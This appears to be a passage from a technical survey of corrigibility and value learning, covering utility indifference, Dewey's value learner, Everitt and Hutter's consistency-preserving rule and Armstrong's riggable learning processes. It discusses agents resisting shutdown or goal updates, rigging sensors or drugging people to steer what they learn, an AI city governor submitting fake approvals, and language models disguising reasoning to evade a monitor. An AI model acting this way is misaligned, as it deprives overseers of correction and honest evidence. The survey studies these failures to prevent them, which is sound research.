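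Designers can sometimes avoid the conflict by choosing what the algorithm counts as interference. If the training data record the movement the agent intended instead of the random movement it made, Q-learning treats the effect of whisky as part of the environment and learns to avoid whisky. This works only if the interference depends solely on what the agent would do in its present situation, so it would not work for the supervisor who also checks the simulation.

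Whether an algorithm ignores such changes depends on the quantity that its updates make it optimise. Researchers had previously observed that Q-learning ignored them and Sarsa did not, and suggested that the difference was whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following. The results contradict this explanation, because Virtual Sarsa learns about its current policy yet behaves like Q-learning.

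These were small tasks with few possible states, and they do not show how a large language model would respond to a change in its goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how such models rate the prospect. The researchers took pairs of outcomes where a model preferred one to the other, described a future in which that preference had reversed, and compared the severity of the reversal with the utility the model gave that future. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. The test measures only how a model rates a described future, and the paper notes that the result does not show models actively resisting such changes.

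### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to keep an agent's foresight without giving it a reason to resist correction. Designers may need to change an agent's goal because they specified it badly, the agent learned it wrongly, or they now want something else. Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates through designated channels.

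The construction first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to prevent one by taking steps that would reduce the value it achieves. It then replaces the agent's goal with a new one. Under the new goal, the immediate reward for each action is the total value expected from it under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal.

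In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a square where it may be asked to shut down. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose, using invented values, that the original goal gives the direct route 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, and gives the detour 8 in either case. The agent would take the direct route and refuse. If designers banned only refusal, it would make the detour.

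Under the new goal, the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 8 before any bonus, whether the agent accepts or refuses shutdown, because the calculation always assumes refusal. A bonus of 0.1 for accepting makes the direct route with acceptance the best option, at 10.1. The agent behaves as efficiently as before and shuts down on request.

Hudson proves that, for any goal that does not directly value the agent having a particular goal, the new version is corrigible and performs as well as the original until the first update. The performance result assumes that the same action leads to the same outcomes whatever the agent's goal. Preventing an update must also require the agent to give something up. If the button that prevents the update lay on the direct route and took no time to press, the new goal would not discourage the agent from pressing it.

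The agent also needs a good estimate of what would have happened if it had refused an update, which it never observes when it accepts one. In Hudson's grid-world experiments, agents trained in the standard way resisted updates, while agents trained on the transformed goals accepted them. Hudson also found that putting a version of the goal in language models' prompts greatly reduced how often they disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. That experiment tested whether models follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, which is easier than training them to have it.

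## How an agent that learns its values can gain by steering the evidence

An assistant that aims to make whatever its owner wants has no reason to avoid learning what that is. But it learns from evidence that its own actions may affect. Without altering its code or learning rule, such a value learner might arrange to receive evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

### Dewey's value learner

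*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's theory that highly intelligent machines will repeatedly improve themselves. How well the future matches human values would then depend on the machines' goals. Dewey argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since this is not a human goal, such agents would often work against people.

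*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes programmers who reward AIXI by pressing a button when they like what it does. To stop AIXI from seizing the button, they could replace it with a box inside the agent that issues rewards and punishes any attempt to modify the box. But an agent that wants high rewards from the box still gains by taking it over.

Dewey's *observation-utility maximiser* uses the box differently. It predicts the outcome of each plan and runs that prediction through the box before acting. The box in its present form therefore scores any plan to break into it, and gives the plan a low score. After history h, this agent values action a at

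Σ P(h′ | ha) · U(h′), summed over future histories h′.

Here h′ is a complete record of actions and observations up to the agent's planning horizon, and U is a fixed utility function. A fixed function does not by itself prevent self-delusion. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker also has one, but it uses the delusion box because its function depends only on observations.

Somebody also has to write U. Dewey's value learner avoids this by averaging over many candidate functions:

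Σ P(h′ | ha) · [ Σ P(U | h′) · U(h′) ], with the inner sum over candidates U.

P(U | h′) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything in the future history h′. Designers only have to specify what counts as evidence about the right function.

The formula evaluates each future using the beliefs the agent would hold in that future, which can keep the agent from acting on a reward function it expects to be corrected. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, imagine an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, although the reward function it is learning from their feedback does not yet reflect this. The agent may steal until somebody corrects it if it judges its plans by the current version of that function, but it may never start if it uses the version it expects to have later.

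The drawback is that the action now affects the value in two ways. It changes what happens in h′ and how much weight each candidate function gets when the agent evaluates h′. The agent can therefore gain either by improving the world or by obtaining evidence for a function that already rates the world highly, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose the assistant again thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants tea and a 40 per cent chance of coffee. The right drink is worth 1 if it is tea but only 0.5 if it is coffee, which takes longer to make. The wrong drink is worth −1. Asking the owner is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The assistant could instead play a recording of the owner's voice asking for tea. If its learning rule accepts any such voice as proof, it will be certain that tea is right, so this plan is worth 1. But making tea without a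 genuine answer is worth only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 by the beliefs it held beforehand.

Since the history h′ includes the agent's actions, a better rule could ignore a recording that the assistant itself had played. Dewey's formula allows such a rule but does not specify one.

### Why learning from reward can amount to maximising reward

Everitt and Hutter prove that a value learner using one natural learning rule is equivalent to a reward maximiser. Their agent uses one set of beliefs, B, to predict which state s will follow an action and which reward r it will observe there. A second set, C, assigns each candidate utility function u a prior probability C(u).

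The agent assumes that the reward it observes in a state is the true utility of that state. When it sees r in state s, it rules out every function that gives s a different value, then rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. This gives C(u | s, r), and the value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over s, r and u.

The lemma states that V(a) equals Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r, which is the reward agent's value for the same action. The proof is short:

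1. Take any one state s and reward r. They contribute B(s | a) · B(r | s) multiplied by the sum of C(u | s, r) · u(s) over all functions u.
2. Functions that give s a value other than r now have probability 0, so they add nothing to this sum.
3. Every remaining function has u(s) = r. The sum is therefore r multiplied by the total probability of the remaining functions.
4. That total is 1, so the sum is r.
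5. The same holds for every state and reward, which turns V(a) into the reward agent's formula.

The value learner therefore ranks all actions, including rewiring its sensor, exactly as a reward maximiser would. The prior C(u) no longer appears in the result, so making the prior more accurate would not change the agent's choices, provided that at least one candidate function fits each reward the agent might see.

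The problem is that the agent's two sets of beliefs are inconsistent. The agent uses B to predict the number it will receive, and B accounts for a rigged sensor. But it uses C to interpret that number, and C assumes the number is the judge's honest verdict. The agent can therefore be certain in advance that its sensor will report 1 whatever happens, and still count that report as proof that the state is good.

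### A chess player that loses on purpose

Everitt and Hutter work through a small example. A chess player can bring about a neutral state or a losing one, and can set its sensors to report any reward it likes. It considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral state | Losing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Honest play that leads to the neutral state has an expected reward of 0, because both functions give that state 0. If the player loses with its sensors intact, it expects a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, so its expected reward is −1/3.

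Now suppose it loses and sets its sensors to report 1. Only u₂ gives the losing state a value of 1, so by Bayes' theorem

C(u₂ | losing state, reward 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1.

The player becomes certain of u₂, which assigns 1 to the losing state, so the plan is worth 1. This is the best option available, although the true function assigns −1 to the result. The player has to lose because the two functions disagree only about the losing state. No false reward could raise the value of the neutral state above 0 under either function.

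Rigging the sensors doesn't change the game, so the losing state is still worth −1/3 under the player's prior beliefs. Everitt and Hutter's remedy, which forbids actions expected to shift the evidence, makes the player use this value.

Everitt and Hutter also consider merging the two sets of beliefs into one. The player would then have a probability for each observed reward given both the state of its sensors and the reward the judge had issued. It would know that the rigged sensor reports 1 whether u₁ or u₂ is correct, so the report would leave their probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3. They expect this would probably solve the problem directly. But designers would have to specify how the sensors distort the reward in every state, which Everitt and Hutter fear is too hard in most settings, especially if people cannot interpret the agent's representation of the world.

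Replacing reward with another kind of evidence does not remove the risk. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a person's utility function from the person's actions. In one version of apprenticeship learning, the agent asks a person what to do. Everitt and Hutter argue that both kinds of agent could manipulate what they see or hear to learn a utility function that is easier to maximize. The lemma does not apply to these agents, because it requires the evidence to be a number equal to the utility.

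### Choosing what to ask

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that learn their values by asking people. *Motivated value selection* occurs when an agent's current values lead it to manipulate the process that determines its later ones. In an extreme case, the agent could falsify its sensors. It could also choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or ask leading questions. If it had to generalise from simple examples, it could pick ones that pointed towards the conclusion it wanted.

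Armstrong's main example, "Cake or Death", is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is good and that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and each cake or death is worth 1 if producing it is good. Before acting, the agent can ask a person which is good, and it will fully accept the answer.

| How the agent judges the future | What it expects to hear | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
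|---|---|---|---|
| By its present values | Either answer, equally likely | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have then | Either answer, equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have then | "Cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. In the top row, it refuses to ask for the same reason the drinks assistant did when it treated its best guess as its goal. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem.

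Judging the future by later values corrects this when the agent doesn't know what answer it will get. If it asks, it expects to make one cake worth 1 or cause three deaths worth 3. The average is 2, which is more than the 1.5 it assigns to three deaths while undecided, so it asks. But if it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", it expects only 1 from asking, so it does better by staying undecided and causing three deaths. Armstrong calls this the sophisticated version.

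If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, and it expected the answer to be "cake", asking would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5. It would then give up anything worth less than 1.5 to get that answer.

The same incentive can appear in an agent that never asks about values. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that works at the door of a concert and later at the bar. At the door, it gives wristbands to people it thinks are old enough to drink. At the bar, it earns a reward of 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 for asking to see identification. A human checks for mistakes 1 per cent of the time, and the robot loses 1 if the check finds one.

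People are as old as they look with probability 2/3. For someone who looks too young, refusing a wristband gives the robot an expected total reward of 0, while giving one yields about 0.99. So the robot gives everybody a wristband. The designers meant the wristband as evidence of age, but the robot uses it to create customers. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedies makes the bar reward depend on whether the person would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification.

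### Conditions for an agent that doesn't manipulate its values

Armstrong's 2015 paper looks for conditions that would prevent motivated value selection. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs have a useful property, often called conservation of expected evidence. If an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, a forecast may move its belief to 90 per cent or 10 per cent, but the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must be 50 per cent. Armstrong proposes a similar condition for values, *conservation of expected ethics*:

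expected later probability of u, if the agent takes action a = present probability of u,

for every utility function u and every action a. An agent that satisfies this can still learn, but it cannot predict the direction in which its values will move. If it knew that a person would say "cake", it would already value only cake, and would gain nothing by not asking.

The condition doesn't cover statements that combine facts and values. Suppose cake and death are each 50 per cent likely to be the right thing to make, and the agent can make three of the easier one or one of the harder one. It will find out which is easier before it acts. If it learns nothing about values, it will make three of the easier one, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But suppose a trusted person is about to tell it that the harder one is right. After hearing this, it would make one of the harder one, worth 1,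 so it would prefer not to hear it. The condition still holds, because the statement leaves cake and death each 50 per cent likely to be right.

Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition by requiring it to hold given any fact h, such as "death is the easy option". An agent that expects to hear that the hard option is right must then already believe that it is. An agent that meets this condition and judges future actions by its future values has no motive for manipulation. But Armstrong does not know how to build such an agent, and suspects that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

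Commenters on the LessWrong post *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* questioned whether any special condition was needed. One argued that if an agent confidently predicts that a person will call its action bad, that prediction is already evidence that the action is bad. Someone replied by comparing the agent to a child who believes that taking a cookie becomes wrong only when his mother says so. He knows what she would say, so he takes the cookie without asking. The disagreement is about whether the answer is evidence of something already true or makes it true. Bayesian reasoning provides the protection in the first case, but designers have to add it in the second.

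In *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong (2016) pointed out that an agent could satisfy the basic condition and still do something terrible. It could build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts what people will say and rewires them to say the opposite. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, neither robot changes the expected result. In Cake or Death, random rewiring is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, the same as asking honestly.

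The stronger condition would seem to exclude both robots if the facts it covers include what people would have said if left alone, because rewiring changes what the agent will come to believe even when that fact is held fixed. But the agent would then need reliable beliefs about answers that nobody gives.

### The indifferent agent

Armstrong's 2015 paper also offers a design that does not depend on probabilities over utility functions. It adapts *utility indifference*, which Armstrong proposed in 2010 for off switches. In that proposal, a shutdown signal goes to a random device that almost always lets it through. Designers change the agent's utility function so that the agent values a world where the signal gets through exactly as much as an otherwise identical world where the device blocks it. The agent then has no reason to prevent the shutdown, and designers do not have to give it false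 beliefs about the switch.

The *indifferent agent* applies this to a change of values. Suppose the agent maximises u, and a signal will tell it to maximise v instead. Leaving aside constants from earlier changes, its utility after the switch becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

E(v | switch) is the amount of v the agent expects to achieve if the signal gets through, and E(u | no switch) is the amount of u it expects to achieve if the device permanently blocks the signal. Suppose these are 3 and 10. After the switch, the agent's utility is v − 3 + 10. Since the agent expects v to be 3, it expects a total of 10, the same as without the switch. If it arranged to receive an easier goal with an expected value of 50, the formula would subtract 50 instead of 3, and the expected total would still be 10.

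The agent therefore gains nothing by blocking the change, bringing it about or choosing an easier v. After the switch, the two expectations are fixed numbers that no longer affect its choices. Armstrong proves that the agent acts to maximise only u before the switch and only v afterwards, provided that it can achieve only a limited amount of either.

This indifference has drawbacks. Before the switch, the agent plans as though it will always pursue u. If it can gain 5 units of u now or 6 later, it waits for the 6, even if it knows that its values will have changed by then and it will never get them. It will also give up anything its later self would care about for a tiny gain in u now.

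The agent also has no reason to protect the equipment that delivers the signal. It might dismantle an off switch for spare parts, or create other agents that lack one. Designers could give the agent a desire to learn, but this would upset the balance that makes it indifferent. Armstrong considers the larger problem of making the sequence of values end somewhere desirable to be still open.

The compensation also has to use the right comparison. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) tests a naive version that gives an agent, on shutdown, the reward it expected once it had reached the point where somebody could press the button. The agent may still avoid that point if it could get more reward by doing so. The paper suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. Hudson notes that a 2020 proposal by Holtman, which adds a term to cancel the expected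 effect of a goal update, has difficulty when the agent and the update signal are part of the world the agent models.

### Whether an abstract learning rule is enough

A defender of Dewey's design can reply that a value learner's updates follow a mathematical rule and are not a physical process. When the agent predicts how good a future will be, it uses P(U | h′), the probability that U is the right utility function given a possible history h′. Rewriting a file that stores the agent's current estimate does not change what this rule implies, so the agent gains nothing from it.

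This reply is correct about tampering with the utility function. For any history h′, Σ P(U | h′) · U(h′) is a single number, so the value learner is an observation-utility maximiser with one fixed, complicated utility function. It uses its current function to evaluate any plan to replace that function.

But the rule's inputs come from the physical world, so an agent can leave the abstract rule unchanged and still choose which histories the rule is applied to. When the chess player loses on purpose, it is still following its learning rule exactly, and under that rule u₂ is certain. The protection therefore depends on whether the rule gives the right answer for histories in which the agent has interfered with its evidence.

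Accurate evidence may not be enough to stop an agent from steering what it learns. *Embedded Agency* describes a hypothetical drug that makes people care only about taking more of it. An agent that learned its values from people could give them the drug to make its job easier. Its sensors would then accurately show that people wanted the drug, and a rule based on what people want at the end of h′ would favor this outcome. The agent would have changed the fact it was supposed to learn. The drug would not affect what the agent learned if its learning process were "uninfluenceable", Armstrong and colleagues' term for a process whose result depends only on facts the agent cannot change.

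## Everitt and Hutter's rule against evidence-changing actions

The value learner in Everitt and Hutter's model is vulnerable because it predicts its rewards with one set of beliefs and interprets them with another. Their remedy keeps both sets of beliefs and the formula for an action's value, but lets the agent consider only actions after which the two sets predict the same rewards.

### Two predictions of the same reward

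B(r | s), the agent's prediction of the reward it will observe in state s, takes account of any changes to its sensors. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true utility of s. To calculate it, the agent adds up the prior probabilities of all the candidate functions that give s that value:

C(r | s) = Σ C(u), summed over functions u with u(s) = r.

Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C agree in every state where the sensors pass on the judge's reward unchanged. If they disagree, something has altered the reward on its way to the agent. An action is *consistency-preserving* if

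B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s the action may lead to.

The chess player that loses on purpose fails this test. The player gives probability 2/3 to a function that values the losing state at −1, and 1/3 to a function that values it at 1, so C(1 | losing state) = 1/3. If the player rigs its sensors to report 1, then B(1 | losing state) = 1, and the rule forbids the action. The rule allows the player to lose with its sensors intact, but losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the player chooses the neutral state, which is worth 0.

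Everitt and Hutter would prefer to allow only actions that leave the sensors intact. But to check this, designers would have to find the sensors in the agent's representation of the world, which they may be unable to read. The test instead needs only the two sets of probabilities, so designers do not have to work out in advance which movements might damage a sensor. The test also applies however the agent would falsify the reward. Drugging the judge would fail it just as rigging the sensor would, provided that B predicts the effect of the drug.

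Everitt and Hutter expect that the rule could be adapted to other kinds of evidence. One example is the assistant that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants tea. If it asks a plain question, its two sets of beliefs, B and C, both give the answer "tea" a probability of 60 per cent. If it plays a recording of the owner asking for tea, B gives that answer a probability of 100 per cent while C still gives it 60 per cent, so the rule forbids playing the recording.

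### Why the agent has nothing to gain

Theorem 14 states that an agent restricted to these actions has no incentive to shift its evidence. The proof first shows that an allowed action cannot change the average of the agent's later beliefs:

1. In state s, the agent's expected later probability for a function u is Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r), summed over rewards r.
2. By Bayes' theorem, C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). Here C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives s the value r, and 0 otherwise.
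3. For an allowed action, B(r | s) equals C(r | s), so the two cancel. This leaves C(u) multiplied by the sum of C(r | s, u) over all rewards.
4. Each function gives s exactly one value, so that sum is 1 and the result is C(u), the prior probability.

Substituting this into the value learner's formula gives

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over s and u.

The observed reward no longer appears in the quantity the agent maximizes, so the agent chooses as though it had a fixed utility function, the average of the candidate utility functions weighted by their prior probabilities. Everitt and Hutter therefore rate the design as both easy to control and free of wireheading, the only one of the four they compare to get both ratings.

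The value learner ranks actions by expected reward with or without the rule. The rule's protection comes entirely from limiting the agent to actions for which, by the equivalence lemma, expected reward equals expected true utility.

The first part of the proof is a version of conservation of expected ethics, Armstrong's condition that an agent's actions must not change the expected result of its value learning. Everitt and Hutter require this to hold in each state the action may lead to, not just on average across them. Suppose a move leads to position A or position B with equal probability. The player considers two functions equally likely. One gives A the value 1 and B the value −1, and the other does the reverse. If the player rigs its sensors to report 1 in either position, it will become certain of the first function in A and of the second in B. Each function's average probability is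 still 1/2, but the player now values the move at 1 instead of the 0 implied by its prior beliefs.

Everitt and Hutter ask whether they could relax their test so that B and C have to match only on average over states. For a single step, Theorem 14's formula would still hold, because expected reward depends only on the average. But false rewards in one state could then cancel false rewards in another, and the player could learn the wrong function in both.

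### How the agent can still learn

The rule requires the average of the agent's possible later beliefs to equal its current belief, but what the agent observes can still change its belief. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not make anyone more confident that there is milk, but seeing milk should. A self-deluding agent would open the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of its eyes.

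For example, if the chess player loses with its sensors intact, whichever reward it receives will make it certain of one function, so it will have nothing left to learn.

Designers could instead build an agent that maximises Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), with no rule about actions. Everitt and Hutter reject this because an agent that used the same C(u) at every step would never learn. If it updated C(u) after each reward, it would again have a motive to stop its own learning. To avoid this, their agent judges outcomes by its later beliefs, but the proof covers only an agent that acts once and so never uses what it learns.

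### Delusions that pass the test

The test compares predictions of reward and does not examine the sensors, so it can allow some delusions. Everitt and Hutter state that, in the chess game, sensors that always report 0 and sensors that reverse the sign of the reward both pass the test, whether the player brings about the neutral state or the losing one.

Actions that alter the sensor pass in the neutral state, because both candidate functions give that state 0, so C(0 | neutral state) = 1, and both kinds of altered sensor report 0. In the losing state, however, C gives probability 2/3 to −1, zero to 0 and 1/3 to 1, and an action passes only if B gives the same three probabilities.

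| Sensors in the losing state | B(−1) | B(0) | B(1) | Passes the test? | Value by the unrestricted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Always report 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Undefined |
| Reverse the sign | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | No | 1/3 |
| Always report 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | 1 |

Sensors that always report 0 fail because neither function assigns 0 to the losing state. Bayes' theorem then requires dividing by zero, so the player cannot update its beliefs.

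Reversing the sign also changes the expected result of learning. The player would see 1 with probability 2/3 and then become certain of the function that assigns 1 to losing, so the expected probability of that function would rise from 1/3 to 2/3. The example's text gives this action a value of −1/3, but the formula in Theorem 14 applies only to actions that pass the test. The unrestricted formula gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3. If the rule allowed this action, the player would prefer it to the neutral state and lose on purpose.

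The mistake is in the example and does not affect the theorem. The rule, as the paper defines it, forbids both delusions in the losing state, and the player still chooses the neutral one.

The rule would allow sign reversal in the losing state if the two functions were equally likely, because B and C would both give −1 and 1 a probability of 1/2. If the judge issued −1, the player would see 1 and become certain of the wrong function. Armstrong illustrated the same weakness with a robot that predicts people's answers and rewires them to say the opposite. Theorem 14 still holds because the player does not expect to gain by reversing the sign, but it does not expect to lose either.

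Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could delude itself through an allowed action. They consider this unlikely, because tampering with sensors usually takes deliberate effort that the agent could spend on something else. They also expect the agent to prefer accurate evidence, since altering a signal can never make it more informative. But an agent that acts only once has no use for better evidence, so it would have this preference only if it had later decisions to make, which their model leaves out.

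A delusion that is harmless at first could also become harmful when the player has later decisions to make. Suppose the player chose the neutral state with sensors stuck at 0 and then had to keep playing under the same rule. B would predict a reward of 0 in every position, so the player could make only moves certain to lead to positions worth 0 and could no longer try to win.

### A test with twenty states

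Everitt and Hutter also tested the rule in a small simulation. Each of its 20 states combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensors: intact, reversing the sign, always reporting −3 or always reporting 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions were built from constants, straight lines and sine waves, with simpler ones more probable. The agent could move directly to any state.

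An agent that maximised reward always chose a state where the sensors reported 3. The value learner first worked out the probabilities of the ten functions from two states where the sensors were intact, then chose among the actions that passed the test. Under most settings, only states with intact sensors passed. Sign reversal usually failed because the prior was not symmetrical, which agrees with the calculation for the losing state.

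The simulation shows that an agent can apply the rule when its beliefs are accurate. Everitt and Hutter built B from an exact description of how each sensor condition changes the reward. Without that description, the agent would have to learn those effects from experience, and they did not test whether it could.

### What the rule requires

The design depends on a prior C(u) that agrees with B wherever the sensors are intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest extracting it from B with the help of a few states in which designers are sure the agent is not deluding itself, perhaps because they have run it under controlled conditions. Each such state gives a set of equations, one for each reward:

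B(r | s) = Σ C(u) · C(r | s, u), summed over functions u.

Designers know B(r | s) and need to work out C(u). In the chess example, the losing state with intact sensors is enough to do this. B gives −1 a probability of 2/3 in that state, and only one function assigns the state −1, so that function has a probability of 2/3. The neutral state would not help, because both functions give it the same value. In general, designers need at least as many states as the number of functions divided by the number of possible rewards. For the simulation this is 10/7, so at least two states were necessary, and two well-chosen ones were enough.

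With a realistic set of utility functions, there may be no prior that matches B exactly. The rule would then have to allow some mismatch, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how much it can tolerate. For a single step, the equivalence lemma limits the effect of a mismatch, provided that at least one candidate function fits each reward the agent might see. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the differences between B(r | s) and C(r | s) add up to at most 0.05 in each state, then the value of an action differs from Theorem 14's formula by at most 0.05. An agent that acted many times might be able to gain a little from the mismatch each time.

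At least one action must also pass the test, or the agent has nothing it is allowed to do.

Everitt and Hutter can show that the agent learns the *true* utility function only if they also assume that the sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately alters them. Theorem 14 shows that the agent has no motive to alter them, but a fault or a person could still falsify its rewards. The agent would then treat the false rewards as genuine evidence.

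Theorem 14 covers only attempts to shift belief from one candidate function to another, so the design also needs candidates that meet the inner-state condition.

### Extending the rule to many steps

Everitt and Hutter named a version for many steps as the natural next development, and their 2018 report contains one, which they call *corruption detection*. Here the agent has a separate component, the reward predictor, that learns the reward function from data people provide. The agent considers whole policies, and a policy passes if, for every possible reward function R,

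current probability of R = Σ P(data | policy) · (probability of R after that data), summed over possible future data.

The agent's model of the world supplies P(data | policy), and the reward predictor supplies the probabilities of R. As in the 2016 design, the agent uses one set of beliefs to check the other.

The report describes a hypothetical AI that governs a city and learns what residents want from a web form. The AI discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes, and soon it approves all its own actions. Under the new rule, the AI would foresee that its entries would make the reward predictor more confident that residents approved of its plans, so the policy of submitting them would fail the rule's test.

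Without such a test, the gain from false data can be large. In another of the report's examples, the reward predictor looks up each history in a table of past data. The true reward is always below 0.5, but one policy keeps adding entries that rate the current history at 1. If each later step counts for 90 per cent of the one before, this policy has a predicted value of 10, while a policy that adds no false entries has a value below 5. Everitt and Hutter prove that if two policies pass the test and lead to the same actions and observations, the agent values them equally even if they produce different data. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer a policy just because its data mislead the reward predictor. It may still corrupt data as a side effect of actions it takes for other reasons.

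The new test can also forbid honest behaviour. Suppose the drinks assistant sees its owner take out a teapot and becomes 95 per cent sure that the answer to its question will be "tea". If its reward predictor learns only from answers, the predictor still puts tea at 60 per cent. The assistant now expects a plain question to raise that figure, so asking fails the test even though it involves no manipulation. In the worst case, where the agent can predict exactly what the reward predictor will learn, Everitt and Hutter warn that there may be no policy that passes.

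Everitt and Hutter mention a partial solution, which they credit to work by Armstrong, Pedro Ortega and Jan Leike. The agent compares the expected later belief with the belief it would expect under some default policy, rather than with its current belief. If the default is to ask plainly, the expected belief in tea is 95 per cent, so the rule allows a plain question but not a recording that guarantees the answer "tea". Designers then have to choose a default that does not itself manipulate the evidence.

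The test is unnecessary if the agent uses a single set of Bayesian beliefs both to predict data and to learn from it, because its expected later belief then always equals its current one. Everitt and Hutter note that this may take too much computation, and that engineers often find it easier to build systems from separate parts. But with corruption detection, each part must still reason in a Bayesian way, and the test makes the system more complex. They do not consider either design clearly easier to build.

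Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) later tried a related idea on trained agents in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their method screens the data an agent learns from instead of its actions. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without learning from that experience. It discards the experience if learning from it would lead to behaviour that its current estimate of value rates lower. The method needs initial data free of reward hacking, much as Everitt and Hutter's rule needs a few states in which the sensors are certain to be intact.

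## Learning processes that the agent's actions cannot influence

Corruption detection rules out policies that would shift what an agent learns about its reward function. Designers could instead choose a learning process that no policy can influence. Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions for such a process and work out how an agent may behave if its learning process meets neither.

### Two conditions on a learning process

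In their model, an agent acts for a fixed number of steps, producing a complete history h. A learning process then assigns each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h). Like Dewey's value learner, the agent values a policy by its expected reward, weighting each reward function by its probability at the end.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent expects to learn the same reward function whatever policy it follows. The expected function is an average of the candidates,

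Σ P(h | policy) · P(R | h) · R, summed over h and R,

and the policy must make no difference to it, either at the start or after any later history. Otherwise the process is riggable. The condition closely resembles Armstrong's earlier one, conservation of expected ethics.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if each possible environment μ settles the probabilities of the reward functions in advance, and the agent learns about its reward only by learning which environment it is in:

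P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over environments μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent cannot expect its beliefs about a fixed fact to move in a particular direction. But some unriggable processes can be influenced. In the example of the child who asks one parent about a career and accepts the answer, which of these conditions hold depends on the child's beliefs about the parents.

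| What the child believes | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

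When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the child cannot expect to gain by choosing one parent over the other. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of banking by asking the mother and of medicine by asking the father. No fact about the environment can make both careers certain, so the child's choice of parent must determine the result.

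Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show that an agent can still have reason to manipulate an unriggable learning process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

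Their Theorem 4 is a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps over a larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The two processes lead to the same behaviour. For the child with four equally likely pairs of answers, the new process assigns these functions:

- 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function, if both parents would say "banker";
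- the reverse, if both would say "doctor";
- half of each function, if they would disagree.

If the agent hears "banker" from either parent, two environments remain equally likely, and the average of their reward functions is the banker reward function. By the same theorem, the chess player also has an uninfluenceable learning process under which it would still lose on purpose. Designers still have to choose the right facts for the reward to depend on, because an uninfluenceable process only ensures that those facts are outside the agent's control.

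### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can make an agent choose a plan that is worse than another by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right.

| Choice | Reward by the banker function | Reward by the doctor function | Function the child learns | Reward the child expects |
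|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 according to both functions. The child still asks the mother, because it compares 9 under one function with 1 under the other.

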